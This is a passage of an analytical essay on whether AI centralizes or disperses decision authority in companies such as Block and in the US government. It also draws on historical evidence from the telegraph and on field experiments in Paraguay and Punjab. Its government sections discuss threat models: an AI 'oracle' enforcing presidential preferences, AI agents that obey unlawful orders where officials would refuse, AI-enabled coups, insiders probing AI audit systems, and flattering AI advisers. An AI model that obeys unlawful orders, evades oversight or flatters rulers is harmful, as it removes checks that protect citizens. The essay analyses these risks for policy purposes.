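But a list of failures doesn't show which one to fix first. Suppose the system fails 1,000 times because merchants want cheaper loans, and 200 times because they want a feature that would earn Block more in fees. The choice depends on whether Block puts merchants' costs ahead of its own income. The list also depends on what the system tries to offer, so whoever sets its aims has influenced the choice before any employee sees the list.

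Lending would involve the system more directly. In one of the essay's examples, the system detects that a restaurant is likely to run short of cash, arranges a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner looks for one. The owner can refuse, but nobody at Block needs to consider that restaurant individually.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In an invented example, a $10,000 loan earns Block $500 if the merchant repays it and loses $10,000 if he doesn't. The loan is worth making if the chance of default is below about 4.8%. If Block also counts the harm that a bad debt does to the merchant as a $3,000 loss, the limit falls to about 3.7%. Merchants whose risk lies between the two limits get an offer only under the first rule. AI may estimate each merchant's risk, but the person who chooses the rule decides thousands of cases at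 once.

The directly responsible individuals would set priorities and could make large decisions without asking a chain of superiors. This would disperse authority, within limits. The essay doesn't explain who appoints them, chooses their problems or takes a problem away after 90 days, and it gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them. If one needs the lending team to help keep merchants and another needs it to stop fraud in the same week, someone has to choose. With so few layers, that person might be Dorsey or one of his direct reports.

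Block made one very large decision about resources, the February job cuts, before its new structure was in place. Amrita Ahuja, the company's chief financial and operating officer, told Fortune (2026) that there was no percentage target from the top. Leaders across the company drew up their own plans, which had to protect service reliability, risk management, legal compliance and the ability to develop new products. On this account, those leaders had considerable authority over where to cut, within company-wide aims, while most employees had none.

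People would also keep decisions that involve ethics, unfamiliar situations or mistakes that could threaten the company. This resembles management by exception, with the AI system at the bottom of the hierarchy. It doesn't settle who decides whether a case is unusual enough to need a person. If the system decides, people may never see the cases it wrongly treats as routine.

The world model could make employees more independent by letting them find out what other teams are doing without asking a manager. It could equally give Dorsey a detailed view of work that five layers of managers used to summarize for him. In knowledge-hierarchy terms, it makes knowledge easier for employees to acquire and communication easier for executives. The plan's effect on authority therefore depends on who can see the model, who can change its aims, and how often executives use it to intervene.

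### What has happened at Block since

Dorsey's critics doubted from the start that AI was the reason for the cuts. VentureBeat quoted several who blamed overhiring during the pandemic. Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people then, but disputed that this explained the layoffs. SavvyMonk reports that Block quietly rehired some of the laid-off employees in March.

Block's own figures mostly measure output. Block (2026) told shareholders in May that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to the company's working code as in January. In August, Dorsey said AI was helping Block develop and release products faster with little more than half its former staff, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

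Block also expected its gross profit per employee to rise from $1 million in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported later in March. Most of that increase comes from the job cuts. If a company cuts 40% of its staff and its gross profit grows by 18%, as Block was then forecasting, gross profit per employee rises by 97%. The figure may show that Block can earn as much with fewer people, but it doesn't show whether those people decide more or less than before.

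In July Block released Buzz, a shared workspace in which AI agents are members alongside employees. Buzz logs each agent's actions under the agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Such a log could help an employee supervise her own agents without a manager's help, but it could also let executives supervise them without going through her.

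Ahuja said in October that she expected AI agents to appear on companies' organization charts. Employees would train and deploy the agents, according to *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026). An employee with ten agents would look like a manager on such a chart, much as people who supervise machines count as solvers in Ide and Talamàs's model. That employee might have gained authority over much work without gaining any over other people.

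On 4 November Block told more employees, in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content, that it was eliminating their jobs. The company was changing some reporting lines, using better tools for routine tasks and giving the remaining staff more complex work, according to an internal message that Business Insider reviewed and Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* quoted. The message did not specifically mention AI. Block was still growing, with third-quarter gross profit 22% higher than a year earlier.

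If the new tools settle routine risk cases that employees used to settle, the people who set the tools' rules have gained influence over those decisions. But none of these reports shows who approves a loan at Block, how often employees overrule the tools, or how often Dorsey overrules employees. The reports establish that Block is smaller and releases code faster, but not whether decision authority there has become more dispersed, as Dorsey and Botha predicted, or more centralized.

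### What firms stopped hiring for

The study *Skill Deprioritization* covers many more companies, though it measures hiring instead of authority. It examines job postings by 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It compares companies whose occupations were more exposed to AI with those whose occupations were less exposed. For example, if postings for a skill fell by 30% in the first group and by 10% in the second, the difference would count as the effect of AI.

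Job postings that involved dividing work into tasks fell by 23%, and demand for coordination skills fell by 21.3%. Demand also fell for people to monitor work and handle operational problems that routines don't cover. Demand for people to assign tasks, design incentives or resolve conflicts did not change significantly. The declines grew after the release of GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023.

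This pattern fits part of Dorsey and Botha's argument. Companies wanted fewer people mainly for relaying information and keeping track of things. Their demand held up for people who assign work and settle disputes, which is closer to exercising authority.

The result is weaker evidence about where those people are in the hierarchy, because three different changes would all reduce the number of job postings. A company might hire fewer people to deal with operational problems because workers with AI now solve them alone, which would disperse authority. A small team at headquarters might instead use AI to handle the problems for every site, which would centralize authority. Or AI might solve them without anyone's involvement, in which case no person would have gained authority, except perhaps whoever configured the AI.

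The estimates also assume that, without AI, hiring would have changed in the same way in both groups of companies. That might not hold if companies with many exposed jobs also overhired during the pandemic, as Dorsey admits Block did. The paper presents the results as early signs of what companies expected from AI, not as evidence that they had already reorganized. Today's AI can do far more than the models released in 2022 and 2023, so the early figures may understate the change since then.

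*Skill Deprioritization* cites an earlier study by Dixon and co-authors that comes closer to measuring structure. It found that investment in robots could widen managers' spans of control and flatten hierarchies, partly because machines took over some monitoring and coordination. But spans of control and layers of hierarchy are only indirect evidence of who decides, and the findings may not apply to AI that gives advice, since production-line robots don't.

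### Does AI centralize first and disperse later?

The effect of AI on authority may change as companies learn to use it. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, propose three phases. In their model, companies first use AI for routine tasks without changing their structure. They then pool their data and move decisions to the top, which reduces employees' autonomy. In the last phase, some companies stay centralized, while others retrain employees and use AI to help them make decisions locally.

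Shirangi and Pittinsky derive these propositions from theories of organization and haven't tested them on companies. The order they propose is nearly the reverse of that in an earlier model by Acemoglu, Aghion and co-authors, in which firms delegate while a technology is new and take back control once they have learned from other firms' experience. Both could be right about different decisions. For example, a headquarters might leave workers to experiment with an AI assistant that nobody understands yet, while using better forecasts to set every shop's prices.

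Either way, comparing companies at a single date could mislead, because the difference between a company in its first year with AI and one in its fifth may reflect how long they have used it. Shirangi and Pittinsky cite a study by McElheran and co-authors in which only 5.8% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, so most firms in the study would have been in the first phase. However, the data are several years old, and AI has since spread widely.

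Some articles report theoretical predictions as though they were trends. Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* reports that companies tend to centralize when they put more resources into automation. The claim matches the model by Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, in which automation changes who should decide only if the manager's bias is moderate. This is a reason to expect centralization in some companies, but it does not show that centralization has happened.

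### Supervision by software

A company that employs fewer people to monitor work may still monitor it more closely by using software. The fall in demand for monitoring skills that *Skill Deprioritization* found is therefore not evidence that workers have become freer, and neither is Meta's ratio of 50 employees per manager.

Software can also assign work, set its pace and evaluate the person who does it, which is called algorithmic management. Shirangi and Pittinsky compare it to the methods of Frederick Taylor, an early twentieth-century engineer who broke jobs into standard tasks and had managers decide how workers should do them. Supervisors had to be in the factory to enforce Taylor's rules, but software can apply the same rules to every site at once, so the person who writes them can have a very wide span of control without appearing on the organization chart as anyone's manager.

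Who decides depends a good deal on whether a company measures conduct or results, as the earlier evidence on truckers and plant managers suggested. Amazon measures both when it assesses its employees' use of AI. Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president, told the conference at which Ahuja spoke that the company measures whether employees adopt the tools, then how much they use them, and then outcomes such as the time they save. She called revenue growth the ultimate measure. A company that mainly rewarded results could let employees decide when AI is useful, while one that mainly rewarded adoption would be making part of that decision for them.

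At the same conference, Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the internet company Cloudflare, described a more hopeful possibility. She said thousands of its employees now have software that lets them build their own tools, and the best builders have come from unexpected parts of the company. This is an executive's impression, but it is a plausible example of AI dispersing the power to start projects. An employee who can build a prototype herself doesn't have to persuade a manager to assign her an engineer, though she may still need permission before customers can use what she has built.

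### When approval is the bottleneck

AI makes proposals easier to produce, so the right to approve them could become more important. This is clearest in software development, because companies separate the right to propose a code change from the right to approve it. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and normally someone else reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

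*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and human review came under strain, but the share of changes that the firm later reversed did not rise.

A queue can lengthen much faster than the work that enters it. *Skill Deprioritization* models organizations as queues of problems that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to solve, and the same approach works for reviews. Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten changes a day. In the simplest version of the model, the average time from submission to decision, in working days, is

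1 / (10 − number of changes submitted per day).

If developers submit four changes a day, each takes an average of a sixth of a day, or 80 minutes of an eight-hour day. If they submit eight, the average triples to half a day. At 9.5 changes a day it is two days, and at ten or more the backlog grows without limit.

The reviewer then has a scarce power, but she doesn't necessarily decide more. Suppose developers submit 15 changes a day and she still examines only ten properly. If she chooses which ten, she can shape the product by leaving some proposals at the back of the queue, even if she never rejects one. If her superior chooses, the superior gains that power and she only does the technical checks.

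She could instead spend less time on each change and approve all 15. She would then be less likely to know enough to overrule a proposal. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would keep her formal authority, but much of her real authority would pass to the developers, or to the AI if they hadn't read its code carefully either. Counting her approvals would hide this loss, because she would appear to be making 50% more decisions than before.

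A company could also have AI review the changes, or let low-risk changes through without review. Dropping review would give developers more authority. An AI reviewer that applied headquarters' standards to every team would centralize approval, while one that each team could configure would disperse it. In Xu and colleagues' model, a person checks every output, so it covers neither option.

Block probably faces a version of this problem. If its engineers share the reviewing equally and each now makes 2.5 times as many changes, each also has 2.5 times as many to review, unless AI does some of the reviewing. In its shareholder letter, Block presents the increase as a gain in speed, and it may well be one, but a person or an AI still has to approve the changes.

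A company could measure the share of its code changes that still involve a person, but that wouldn't show who decides either. A change would count the same whether an engineer redesigned a system with AI's help or only told the AI to try again, and whether that engineer was junior or senior. If the share fell from 90% to 50%, AI would be making more of the changes without people, but the remaining human decisions could be spread across the company or concentrated among a few people.

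### The survey that is missing

No survey of firms using AI is equivalent to Bloom and colleagues' survey of plant managers. Repeating that survey with AI as the technology would show whether managers who use AI can spend more without approval, and whether they or headquarters choose new products and hire staff. Surveying the same firms before and after they adopt AI would be even better, because firms that already delegate may choose different systems from those that don't.

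Researchers would also need to add survey questions about whether a plant's employees use AI to learn, to get answers or to do the work, and about who writes the AI's instructions. Companies that log their AI agents' actions could also count how often employees reject a recommendation and record what happens when they do. Without such questions, the survey could miss a large shift in real authority. A plant manager who may spend $100,000 without approval would report the same limit as before, even if he now always buys the machine that headquarters' AI recommends.

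## The case that AI centralizes control of the state, and the replies

A government official who signs permits could keep her formal authority but lose most of her real authority, like a plant manager who always follows headquarters' AI. How much this would centralize a government depends on what keeps its decisions dispersed now, and the law is only part of that.

### Why rulers delegate

Heads of government delegate because no one person can know about millions of cases, give instructions on each one and watch the people who handle them. Rozenshtein (2025) notes in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that the US president is one person running 400 agencies with nearly 3 million employees. Officials may misread an instruction, delay acting on it or never learn what the president wants. In 1952 President Truman predicted that his successor, Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do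 this! Do that!" and nothing would happen.

Officials can also refuse. According to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), the heads of the Treasury and the tax service declined to use a White House list of President Nixon's enemies to choose whom to audit. Nixon could have dismissed them, but they believed they had an independent duty to apply the law faithfully.

The president's formal authority over officials has recently grown. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* says the ruling probably also covers similar commissions that issue binding rules and judge claims. A separate rule makes some career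 officials easier to dismiss.

The Court's decision reflects the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president. In the version that Bernstein and Rodriguez (2023) describe, every level of government should know the president's preferences and carry them out. But a president with the power to dismiss officials still doesn't know what those officials are doing. Rozenshtein argues that AI could close much of this gap between formal and real authority.

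### What a president could do with AI

Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four would extend what a president can do:

- AI-enabled attacks could create an almost permanent emergency, and courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies.
- AI could detect every violation of a law, including minor ones that Congress expected officials to overlook when it set harsh penalties.
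- The government could flood public debate with messages tailored to each person.
- Secret military systems that nobody can fully explain could act before Congress or a court had time to intervene.

These powers would strengthen the president against Congress, the courts and the public, but they would not necessarily give the president more control over officials. The last of these powers could even reduce that control. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a military AI system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid at 3:47 a.m. and disables the attacker's networks within three minutes, but the president doesn't learn about it until breakfast.

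Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would change who decides inside the government. An AI system would learn the president's preferences and apply them throughout the agencies.

### One permit, with and without the system

Suppose a company wants to fill two acres of marsh to build a gas pipeline. An official in a regional office reads the application, visits the site and learns that the pipeline could go around the marsh at some extra cost. The rules require her to weigh harm against benefit, which leaves room for judgment, and she refuses the permit. If another office objects, the two offices try to settle the dispute themselves, involving their superiors only if they can't agree, and the president never hears about it.

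In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2025 conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described the alternative as an "oracle" that officials must consult before they act. The White House would train it on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving more weight to recent ones.

The official now has to submit her refusal to this system before she can issue it. The president has never mentioned the marsh but has often promised more energy production, so the system predicts that he would grant the permit and returns her draft. She can rewrite it, or explain to a superior why she disagrees with the president. She still signs the permit, but she has lost most of her real authority over it. In a more automated version, the system would issue the permit itself.

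To keep the system accurate, White House staff would occasionally show the president a few of its decisions and adjust it based on his reactions. Suppose it makes a million decisions a year and he reviews ten random ones a week. If it misjudges his wishes in 1% of cases, he will almost certainly see a mistake within a year. But if someone has biased only 100 of those decisions, such as those involving one company, he has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them that year. He would control the system's general direction, but the people who train and adjust it could control many of the details.

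They would have influence even if they were honest, because someone has to decide how much a speech about gas should count against a promise to protect duck hunting. Decisions would therefore move towards the White House, but not all the way to the president.

The president's limited time would hardly restrict how many decisions the system could influence, because it would send out copies of his predicted answers.

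The official keeps some influence because the system's only information about the marsh comes from her reports. If she explains in her draft that the pipeline could go around the marsh, the system might accept the refusal. Goldsmith made a related objection, that officials discover new facts by deliberating with other agencies, and asked what would happen to that process. Rozenshtein replied that whether government still needs human deliberation is an empirical question.

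Goldsmith also doubted that a system could learn preferences that keep changing. He gave the example of a second military strike on a boat near Venezuela, which Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Rozenshtein conceded that AI would add least in such prominent cases, where the president's advisers already try to work out his wishes. He thought it would matter most in obscure offices, and in routine decisions about asylum, Social Security or import fees. A new president could switch an asylum system from refusing almost everyone to accepting almost everyone.

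A president might also prefer to train some systems on the judgment of a trusted defence secretary, who might in turn choose a specialist's. Goldsmith suggested this could produce many oracles at different levels. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought the arrangement would still strengthen presidential control.

Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build all this within three to five years. That is now a stronger objection than doubts about the technology, because in 2026 AI produced the advanced mathematical proofs that Rozenshtein had expected by 2030. But Rozenshtein's argument doesn't depend on the whole system working. He claims only that AI may follow a president's wishes better than officials do, and he thinks even a 10% more powerful president would matter a great deal.

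### Sending information up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, expects a bigger change from AI that brings information up to the president. DiNapoli imagines a model for the president's own use, with separate agents that draw on data from departments such as State, Defense and the Treasury. It could suggest courses of action in a crisis and test the advice of the president's staff.

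The president could then overrule subordinates more often, like any superior with better information. DiNapoli's model would mainly affect large decisions and Rozenshtein's system small ones, but they would be more powerful together. For example, the president could use a system that read every draft permit to find out which offices refuse the most pipelines.

The law would restrict such a model less than it restricts AI elsewhere in government. DiNapoli explains that most current limits come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president does not have to follow. The Constitution would still limit surveillance of Americans, and a records law would probably require the White House to keep some of the model's advice. Whether a president may simply defer to a model is an open question.

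### Subordinates who cannot refuse

An official who must consult an AI system can still resign, leak a document or refuse to sign, but those checks disappear if AI replaces her. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, list reasons a person might resist an unlawful order. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, a later president might prosecute those who obey, and many employees have moral objections. None of these reasons would apply to AI systems, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect builders to optimize them for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

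People also expose abuses, as they did at the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Suppose each person involved in an abuse has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If the abuse requires 1,000 people, someone will almost certainly reveal it. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance of exposure is about 18%, and probably lower in practice because a ruler would choose the 20 most loyal.

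Speed also weakens the courts as a check, because they can stop an unlawful programme only if they have time to act. If AI completes the programme in a day, the people harmed can only seek compensation, which is harder to win against the federal government.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the argument to seizing power. A would-be dictator has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat him whatever the law said. If AI could do their work, a small group might need hardly anyone else. This is a larger danger than the permit system, but it requires much more of AI, which would have to replace people in jobs that include the use of force.

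Companies could train a government's AI to refuse unlawful orders, as they already train their models to refuse some requests. But a supplier that decides what the AI refuses gains some of the authority that officials lose, and governments may not accept that, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. Human refusal is also an unreliable check, since officials have often carried out terrible orders.

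### Is control by an elected president democratic?

Unlike the president, the official who refused the pipeline was not elected. Goldsmith asked why stronger presidential control would be a bad thing, or amount to dictatorship, if the AI obeyed the law. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*, writing that officials are accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove those officials.

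This reply is that AI would centralize decisions, but that the result is defensible. It is persuasive when a president has campaigned on an issue and officials are obstructing the policy. It is weaker in the marsh case, because voters who wanted more energy didn't necessarily want that permit, and they can't hold the president responsible for a choice they never hear about.

Rozenshtein raises another view of democracy, in which a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service better expresses the public will. He also asks supporters of a strong presidency to imagine the other party holding the same power. This tests whether they support the power itself or only the person who has it now, though it doesn't prove that officials should resist elected leaders.

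### Systems that outlast presidents

AI might instead make the bureaucracy harder to control. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* makes this case in its headline. In April 2026 a federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial. Agencies put 445 of the total in the "high-impact" class, which is for AI that can influence decisions affecting someone's legal position or material circumstances.

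A new president can replace the head of an agency in a day, but replacing software that thousands of employees use to process claims could take years and might require the supplier's help. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models how temporary pressure to modernize can leave later governments with systems that are hard to undo.

But an AI system may be easy to adjust even if it is hard to remove. If the White House controls the system's settings, it can change huge numbers of decisions faster than it could persuade thousands of officials. If the agency or its supplier controls the settings, the president may have less power than before. The inventory's totals don't show who controls the settings, so they don't support either side.

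### Expertise for everyone else

Courts, legislatures and citizens could use AI too. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that since 1887 Congress has relied on expert agencies to deal with new technology, but has struggled to oversee work it can't understand. Courts have the same difficulty. When the Supreme Court discussed a technical air pollution case, Justice Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

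Procedures meant to keep agencies accountable have made their decisions harder to follow. A recent revision of one air-quality standard changed a single number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo thinks AI could let judges, members of Congress and the public query such a record directly and find the assumptions the decision depends on.

In the pipeline example, a judge could use AI to compare thousands of permit decisions and find that companies friendly to the president always get approved. The town beside the marsh could analyse the flood risk without hiring consultants, and residents could write a competent appeal. The knowledge hierarchy model predicts this kind of dispersal when knowledge becomes easier to acquire.

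Knowledge is most useful to people who have the authority to act on it. A judge can block the permit, but a member of Congress who discovers the same pattern has to persuade a majority. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the president to gain most by default, because the executive branch acts as a unit more easily than Congress does and has more tasks that AI can do. The government also holds the records, and if it keeps the permit files secret, the judge's AI has nothing to compare. This reply is therefore weakest in national security.

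### What rulers cannot see

Dictators find it especially hard to get good information. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn their habit of concentrating information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reply that AI would inherit the false information such governments produce. People hide opinions that might get them punished, and officials falsify numbers their careers depend on. In early 2020 the authorities in Wuhan repeatedly reported no new cases of a mysterious disease, although China had built an online reporting system after an earlier epidemic. AI could make such errors look objective.

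*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes a test of this argument by Eddie Yang, who used 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a Chinese company's model for rating the political sensitivity of posts. Because people censored themselves, the data were a poor guide to what they might say in a crisis. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly. A dictator can therefore reduce the problem by using information from freer countries, although people there talk about different things.

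The newest version of the argument is about errors that remain even with good data. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches nearly all ten but flags about 10,000 innocent people. If the government makes the system less sensitive, it flags fewer innocent people but misses more threats. People also change their behaviour to avoid detection, and local officials misuse such systems. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank customers' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

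Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". That may be true, but a ruler doesn't need a perfect one. In a population of one million, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would list about ten innocent people, compared with 10,000 at an error rate of one in 100. AI agents could also investigate 10,000 suspects more cheaply than the police can, and some rulers don't mind punishing the innocent. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people the state already suspects, and that citizens censor themselves when they merely believe they are being watched.

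*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes the opposite feedback loop, in which surveillance provides data for AI research and better AI then improves surveillance and censorship. Both loops could operate at once because they involve different information. A camera records where someone goes even if he lies about his opinions, so more footage may help the state follow him without revealing what he thinks. AI may therefore help dictators enforce their decisions more than it helps them make good ones, and a ruler with poor information may still keep control.

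Dictators may also lack competent advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* models a dictator whose repression makes losing power more dangerous for him, so he values loyalty in subordinates above competence and makes more mistakes. AI might offer both loyalty and competence, since it could be capable without being a rival for power. But he would have to let it contradict him, and DiNapoli warns that an AI that flatters a president could create an echo chamber.

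A democratic president could face a mild form of the same problem. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, reportedly set up AI to review employees' emails about their work. Rozenshtein points out that similar software could look for signs of disloyalty. Officials who expected that would put fewer honest objections in writing, leaving the president's own model with less information from their messages. Using AI to watch officials could therefore make it less useful for informing the president.

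### What safeguards would change

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes requiring Congress's approval before the government uses AI in the areas where abuse would be most dangerous. Congress would list those areas, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Using AI in them would be illegal by default, except for testing and some narrow systems. Officials who deliberately broke the rule, and suppliers who helped them, could face penalties.

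To use AI in one of these areas, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and the people allowed to operate it. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to permit the system. The law might expire after a fixed time, or it might allow security updates but not new uses. O'Keefe compares the process to the Senate's hearings for senior officials, since one AI system could do the work of a whole department. A new congressional office would supply technical advice, with separate staff for each party.

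O'Keefe's plan would mainly shift the burden of winning votes in Congress from the president's opponents to the president. Normally a president can veto a bill that restricts government AI, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override. Under the plan, the president would need a majority in both houses before using the AI at all. But Congress would have to pass the plan first, probably over a veto, and a Congress loyal to the president could approve everything.

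O'Keefe would exempt the work of many agencies, so the plan might not cover the pipeline permit, but Caputo's proposals would. An agency would have to keep a file recording each AI system's purpose, tests and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to follow the legal procedure for changing a rule, so the White House could not secretly give energy more weight in every wetlands case. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, not because of its expertise.

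Peterson warns that such checks could help a later government abuse the system. Suppose the tax service has AI review the reasons for each audit. A president who wanted to harass opponents would once have had to persuade many officials to invent consistent reasons, but now a few loyal ones could rewrite a justification until the AI passed it, then reuse the wording. Peterson argues that safeguards must also limit how often insiders can probe the system, but doesn't oppose audits. Letting someone outside the agency see a log of rejected drafts would reveal repeated attempts.

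Rozenshtein suggests requiring a person to approve important decisions, so that someone keeps the right to refuse. He admits that this approval could become a formality, as when a programmer approves more code than she can read. He also proposes an independent inspector general for AI, who could see secret systems. The inspector might not stay independent, however. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a fuller version of the article by O'Keefe and colleagues, lists mass firings of inspectors general among recent strains on the system.

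AI that refuses to break the law is the safeguard that most directly answers the obedience argument. Nobody yet knows how to build it reliably, and someone would have to tell it what the law requires when lawyers disagree. If it followed the Justice Department's legal opinions, the executive branch would set the limits on its own AI. If it had to obey court orders automatically, a possibility O'Keefe and colleagues raise, judges would have final authority, provided they could rule before the AI acted.

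## What technology has done to authority inside governments

Communication within governments became much faster long before AI. In the early nineteenth century, a commander on a distant frontier could conquer a city before his government knew he planned to attack. The telegraph allowed the government to learn of such plans and forbid them in time.

### The telegraph and the frontier

In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the political scientist Nicholas Anderson examined 258 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which a great power took territory by force or pressure, and searched the historical record for who had ordered each one. Of the 251 he could classify, commanders or colonial agents had acted without authorization in 55, or 22%. The Russian general Mikhail Cherniaev, for example, took Chimkent in 1864 and Tashkent in 1865 on his own initiative, and the Russian government kept both cities.

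Of 131 acquisitions in territories with a telegraph station, 10 (8%) were unauthorized, compared with 45 of 120 (38%) in territories without one. The telegraph reached distant places late, so the gap could partly reflect distance or the passing of time. Anderson still found a gap of 23 percentage points after controlling for distance, time, war, regime type and state power.

This is good evidence that the right to approve a conquest moved to the capital. It is weaker evidence of who proposed the conquest, because a governor who telegraphed for permission and got it counts as authorized. The data also leave out seizures that the capital refused to keep. The telegraph may have deterred some commanders and let ministers disown others quickly, but either way the capital gained authority.

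Fast communication did not give a government control over an army that was unwilling to obey it. Japan's army in Manchuria invaded the region in 1931 without the government's approval, although it had modern communications. Anderson blames the army's independence from the civilian government. One prime minister lost office, another was assassinated, and within six months the government had accepted the conquest.

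More capable AI can hardly make messages travel faster than they do now, but it could help a central government read far more reports from the frontier, which the telegraph did not do. It would prevent disobedience like that in Manchuria only if it replaced the people who might disobey, as O'Keefe and colleagues fear it will.

### Phones for farm advisers in Paraguay

In 2014 Paraguay's government began giving GPS-enabled phones to agricultural extension agents, the officials who visit farmers to advise them. Supervisors in local offices could then see where the agents were. The government could not afford a phone for every agent, so somebody had to choose who got one.

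Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, used this choice to measure what supervisors knew that the ministry did not. They asked the supervisors of 46 larger offices which half of their agents should get phones to raise effort as much as possible. They then drew lots and followed the answers in only a minority of offices, where the chosen agents got phones first. In the other offices, either every agent got a phone or none did. This showed how a phone affected the agents a supervisor had picked and the ones she had passed over. To measure effort, the researchers telephoned farmers and asked whether the agent had visited in the past week.

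Phones raised the share of farmers who had been visited from 27% to about 33%, and the visits were no shorter. Supervisors also got phones but did not visit their own farmers more often, so the gain probably came from monitoring rather than from the phone's usefulness as a device.

The effect was 15.4 points larger for the agents whom supervisors had picked than for the others. The paper's text gives that figure as the gain among the picked agents, but its regression table shows it is the difference between the two groups. The picked agents gained about 12 points, while visits by the others fell by 3.6 points. That fall could be due to chance, or some agents may have worked less because they resented being watched.

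The supervisors clearly knew something about whom to put under surveillance, but age, sex, distance from farmers, personality and a memory test together explained little of their choices. Politics may have explained some of them, since nearly all the supervisors were registered with the ruling party and they were less likely to choose fellow members.

Dal Bó and colleagues then estimated what would have happened under different ways of handing out the phones.

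| Who chooses | Share of agents given phones | Rise in farmers visited each week |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | 75% | 4.8 points |
| Supervisors | 75% | 7.7 points |
| Ministry, after a pilot experiment | 70% | 9 points |

An agent has about 80 farmers, so these increases come to roughly four, six and seven extra farmers a week for the average agent. A ministry that knew only how far each agent had to travel did worse than the supervisors, but one that could predict from personal traits which agents were performing badly did better than the supervisors at almost every scale, even without a pilot.

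Local discretion therefore helped when phones were scarce and the ministry knew little, but it had no benefit if everyone was to get a phone. The ministry's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers built and tested its selection rules on the same 94 agents. They still conclude that decentralization will bring smaller benefits as information technology improves, the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues found for planning software in factories.

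The phones themselves moved some real authority from agents, who had largely decided how to spend their days, to their supervisors. The ministry could now take over the choice of whom to monitor, but in the experiment it did not use a prediction to do so.

The finding about prediction should also apply to AI, which is good at such tasks. But the ministry's best rule came from a pilot that measured how agents responded to phones. A more capable model might need a smaller pilot, but it would still need data on which agents work harder when watched.

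### Buyers and auditors in Punjab

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat, 2021) describes an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that changed who could decide. It involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who buy ordinary goods such as paper and printer ink for public offices. The accountant general's office has to approve each purchase before the government pays for it, and can delay payment by asking for more documents.

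The researchers randomly divided the officers into four groups. One got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of documents auditors could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third got both, and a fourth carried on as before. The researchers then compared what the groups paid for similar goods.

Giving officers autonomy without bonuses cut prices by 9% without reducing quality. The saving was larger where auditors tended to leave approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect except where auditors gave approval promptly. This may be because suppliers charge more when they expect to wait for payment, and an officer offered a bonus still can't promise quick payment if someone else controls it.

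Monitoring raised performance in Paraguay, but in Punjab performance rose when officials had more freedom from it. These results are compatible because the two kinds of monitoring gave different powers. In Paraguay, supervisors could use phones to see what agents were doing but gained no new power to stop them. The auditors in Punjab could block purchases and had their own reasons for delay. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the Punjab experiment, recommends more autonomy combined with rigorous audits after the purchase.

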